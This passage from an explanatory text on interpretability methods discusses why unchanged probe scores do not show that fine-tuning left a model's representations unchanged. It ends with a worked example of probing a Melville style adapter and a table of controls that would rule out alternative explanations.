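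An adapter trained on an unrelated judgment in the same format showed no such improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the result. But the study doesn't explain the original decline, because the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

### From an unchanged probe to nothing learned

The training study is a direct counterexample to the reverse inference, that an unchanged probe score means tuning taught the model nothing. The chat probe scores had plenty of room to change but stayed the same while the answers got worse. The newspaper probe scores were already near their maximum, which may have hidden a change.

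An unchanged score also doesn't show that the representation is unchanged, as with the rotated states in the two-dimensional example. For the negated statements, fresh probes on OLMo 2 were perfect before and after fine-tuning. But when Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12, this reproduced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed the representation of the statement in a way that affected performance but not the fresh probes' scores.

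A probe trained on simple affirmative statements did detect a change when Laubrock applied it to negated ones. Its d′ rose from −1.28 in the base model to 0.69 in the fine-tuned one. So if a freshly trained probe shows no change in a style study, the study also needs a transferred probe, patching between the two models and a direct measure of the writing.

A model's writing can also mislead us about what it has learned. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes small story-writing models that researchers fine-tuned until they were bad at predicting stories with a twist. When the researchers trained them on such stories again, the models learned from fewer examples than a control model and reached a lower loss, so they had kept something useful that their output no longer showed.

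### From judging texts to writing them

The training study used LoRA, so it shows that a low-rank update can transform a model's output while fresh probes stay nearly the same. A style adapter could do this too. The test with the news probe has a close equivalent for writing. A researcher could fit the semicolon-or-comma probe on the base model, then check whether the tuned model's choices follow that probe more closely than the base model's do. If they do, and adapters trained on other authors don't show the same effect, tuning has probably changed how the model uses information the base model already represented.

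The finding about where the change occurs transfers less easily to a model that writes. Laubrock could separate the states at the text from those at the question because a judge reads the whole text before answering. That separation isn't available during writing, where every token is both text to read and a place to choose the next word. A style adapter also learns from thousands of words without labels, and each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next. The fall of 0.34 comes from general post-training, mostly on conversations, so it doesn't indicate how much a style adapter would change.

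### A worked verdict

Suppose researchers train one rank-8 adapter on Melville. They then use a linear probe on the last token's activations at layer 20 to distinguish his passages from Hawthorne's. The probe correctly classifies 82% of 400 held-out passages with the base model and 91% with the tuned model. They conclude that the model has learned Melville's style at layer 20.

The gain is 36 passages. If the tuned model's probe alone was right on 50 and the base model's alone on 14, McNemar's test gives 36²/64, or about 20, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the passages are independent. These explanations remain:

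| Explanation still open | Control that would remove it |
|---|---|
| The passages come from only a few books | Resample whole books |
| The probe or the choice of layer overfits | Choose settings on the training books only; give whole books random labels |
| The probe detects whaling or names | Match the authors' subjects, mask names and test on new topics |
| Tuning revived memorised passages | Repeat with an author whose work was never public |
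| This one training run was unusual | Train several adapters with different seeds |
| Any old prose would produce the gain | Train equal-sized adapters on Trollope and on restated Melville |
| Tuning moved information to the last token | Probe the average of all tokens in both models |
| The model doesn't use the information | Replace the direction's component with the base model's value during writing, and compare with random directions |
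| The replacement damages something else | Score content and fluency, and probe for topic before and after |
| The change comes from another layer | Switch the adapter off in one band of layers at a time |
| The model doesn't write like Melville | Compare both models' output for style and copying |

Suppose that, after the researchers match the passages by subject, the probe's accuracy rises from 71% to 79% with Melville's adapter and from 71% to 77% with Trollope's. The averaged probe's accuracy rises only from 84% to 85%. Replacing the component lowers the style score from 55 to 52, and random replacements lower it to 53. At most, these results show that tuning on nineteenth-century prose gathers evidence about the writer at the last token. Melville's adapter gains only two points more than Trollope's, or eight passages out of 400, and there is almost no sign that the model uses the component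 when it writes.

Other results would support a much stronger claim. Suppose Trollope's adapter adds only one point, the averaged probe improves by six, and the pattern holds across seeds and books. Suppose also that replacing the component lowers the style score from 55 to 35 and leaves content and fluency unchanged, while random replacements have no effect. The researchers could then say that tuning made something about Melville's style easier to decode at layer 20, and that the model's imitation depends on it. They still couldn't say that the model learned this at layer 20, because the weights responsible might be in layer 5.
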